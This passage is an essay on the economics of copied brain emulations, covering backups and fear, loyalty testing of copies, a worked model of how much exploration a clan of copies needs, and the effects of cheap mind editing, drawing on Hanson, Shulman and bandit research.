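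Fear of injury would be worth little to a worker with a recent backup. Hanson expects that emulations will be able to afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes. If stopping for a false alarm wastes one minute and a crash wastes five, a worker should ignore any danger that is less than 20 percent likely. An animal that could die may do best to flee a danger that is only 0.1 percent likely. Alarm would still be useful against losses that a backup couldn't undo. A thief who stole a copy could torture or enslave it, and a mistake could harm a customer who had no backup.

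Fear of ending would be a drawback in a spur. Hanson compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase their memory of the evening. That person could think "I'm about to die" or "I just won't remember this". Hanson expects competition to favour emulations that take the second view.

A copy started from a saved state begins in the mood the worker was in when saved. If that mood is months old and unrelated to today's customers, it is useless as a forecast. A negotiator who keeps running for weeks could still benefit from a mood that changes with the market.

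Copying might strengthen commitment more than any other function. Shulman points out that a firm could put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, or inspect their software, to learn how loyal they were. The results would apply to every other copy from the same state, and the firm could delete each copy before its values had time to change, so testing would cost very little per worker. In the example based on Frank's theory, cutting the cost of checking a partner's character from 1 to 0.1 would raise the honest share of the population from three-quarters to 97.5 percent. With cheap inspection, workers would have less need to display guilt and loyalty, but buyers would still have a reason to choose workers who had them.

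Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same gains, since an emulation could agree to a copy's terms before making the copy. He adds that humans have long been evolving to be loyal to their teams, so making them more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

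### How much exploration a clan would need

For information-gathering, we can estimate how much would be worthwhile. The following example is an illustration with invented values. It makes four assumptions:

- A worker spends a share *e* of its time exploring, and produces nothing during that time.
- The best way to do the job changes with probability *p* each day.
- After a change, the old method loses a share *d* of output until the worker finds the new one.
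- Finding the new method takes 1/(*ke*) days on average, where *k* is higher if changes are easier to find.

The worker always loses *e* by exploring. It also loses *d* for 1/(*ke*) days after each change, and there are *p* changes per day on average, so the total is:

average loss = *e* + *pd*/(*ke*)

More exploration increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at *e* = √(*pd*/*k*).

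Suppose *p* is 0.001, so the best method changes about every 1,000 days. If *d* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, the worker should explore for 2 percent of its time. It will take about 100 days to find each new method, and will lose 4 percent of its output in total. If the job is a hundred times more stable, the best share of time to spend exploring falls only tenfold, to 0.2 percent, because it depends on the square root of *p*.

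The formula never gives exactly zero exploration because it assumes that the job lasts forever. In a job that ends after 250 days, a worker that never explored would lose about 6 days of output on average, while one that explored for 2 percent of its time would lose about 8. A single worker with these values should explore only if the job will last longer than 250 days.

If 1,000 copies do the same job and immediately share what they find, each needs to spend only about 0.06 percent of its time exploring. Together, that is less than the work of one full-time explorer, and they will find a new method in about 3 days. Working separately, they would need the equivalent of 20 full-time explorers and would take 100 days. Sharing also reduces the minimum job length that makes exploration worthwhile from about 250 days to about 8.

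Computer scientists have found the same square root in a related problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) considers payoffs that occasionally jump. Most good methods for constant payoffs try inferior options too rarely to notice when one improves, so the learner has to force itself to explore. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the best rate of forced exploration is proportional to the square root of the number of changes per unit of time.

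A real worker wouldn't know how often its job would change. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) handles this with a learner that explores less and less while nothing changes and restarts its exploration when it detects a change. Some animals behave similarly. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* found that nematode worms rarely sampled a patch of bacteria before feeding if it matched the patches they had recently known. The more it differed, the longer they sampled it. A worker whose owner reset it every morning could not adjust in this way, because it would forget how long the job had been stable, so the clan would have to keep track instead.

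*Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits* gives some support to the assumption that exploring more reveals changes sooner. Wild birds that sampled feeders more often were quicker to rediscover food, but their general tendency to explore did not predict how quickly they found it. An employer who wanted to detect changes might therefore do better to schedule regular checks than to look for workers with curious personalities.

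The assumption of perfect sharing is less realistic. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) proved in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* that a group of learners that can communicate only once is generally faster than a single learner by at most a factor of the square root of the group's size. With more communication, the group can get the full benefit of its size. If 1,000 copies were only 32 times as fast as one, each would need to explore for about 0.36 percent of its time, which adds up to between three and four full-time explorers. This figure is only a rough guide, because the proof concerns the search for a good option, not the detection of changes. Copies of one person may also tend to look in the same places and miss the same things.

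Sharing can even be harmful. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* modelled a colony in which stronger recruitment helped the bees agree on a feeder but could make them slower to leave once it was empty. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* found that people following a moving resource in groups benefited from each other only in some conditions. Its simulations included both individuals that followed anyone and individuals that followed only those doing better than themselves. A clan would need a similarly selective rule, because otherwise a thousand copies could all adopt one copy's mistake.

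The example shows that a stable job can leave very little exploration to do, and that a clan could give all of it to a few copies. It does not show that the other copies would lose the ability to explore. If employers copy whole minds, a payroll clerk will have the same curiosity as the explorer in its clan, but no occasion to use it. The example also does not show that the explorers would need to feel curious, since they might use a program to decide where to look.

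### If editing is cheap, jobs keep changing or copies cannot share

As long as owners can hardly edit emulations, they have to pay for the whole mind, including parts the job never uses.

If editing were cheap, an owner would cut the circuits behind curiosity out of every copy except the explorers to save the cost of running them. Suppose these circuits used 1 percent of the computing that each copy needs. Across 1,000 copies, they would cost as much to run as ten extra workers, about 16 times what the clan would spend on exploration itself. Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but the clan would need only one that worked. Shulman also warns that competition could force clans to adopt profitable changes that increased the risk of insanity or altered their values.

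Editing could also strengthen a trait where it was useful. An owner might make the few explorers more curious than any human, or make a safety inspector more anxious. Members of a clan could then differ far more in temperament than unedited copies of one person would.

If jobs keep changing, the best amount of exploration depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. Hanson expects the economy to double about every month instead of every 15 years, or about 180 times as fast. But a typical emulation would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so a month would feel like 83 years and its world would seem more stable than ours. If working methods changed at the same rate as the economy, the best share of exploration for the single worker would fall from 2 percent to about 0.85 percent.

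For an emulation running at human speed, perhaps because it dealt with human customers, the best method would change every five or six days. Finding each new one would take two days of full-time exploring, so the emulation would do better to stop exploring and accept the 20 percent loss. A thousand copies that shared their findings could keep up by exploring for less than 1 percent of their time, so rapid change can leave curiosity useful only to clans that share what they learn.

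Workers whose jobs changed would also need a wider range of abilities. Hanson expects smarter emulations to specialise more when their jobs are stable and less when they are not. A worker who moved between tasks would have more use for practice, new bonds and moods that responded to events, and its owner would gain less from a copy fitted to one task.

Copied workers would find it hardest to share what they cannot put into words. A copy can send the others a note about a new tax rule, but it cannot easily send them the feel for a difficult client that it has built up over ten years. Hanson argues against Shulman that copies adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind, and that a clan relying on brief copies of a single version could therefore innovate much less. The version that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than a copy specialised in it.

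If workers cannot share their findings at all, each one again explores for 2 percent of its time, but a spur has no reason to explore because whatever it learns is lost when it ends. An employer would then have to choose between cheap copies that never improve and long-lived workers that rest, learn and cost two or three times as much per hour. The long-lived workers would have the most use for curiosity and the most time to play.
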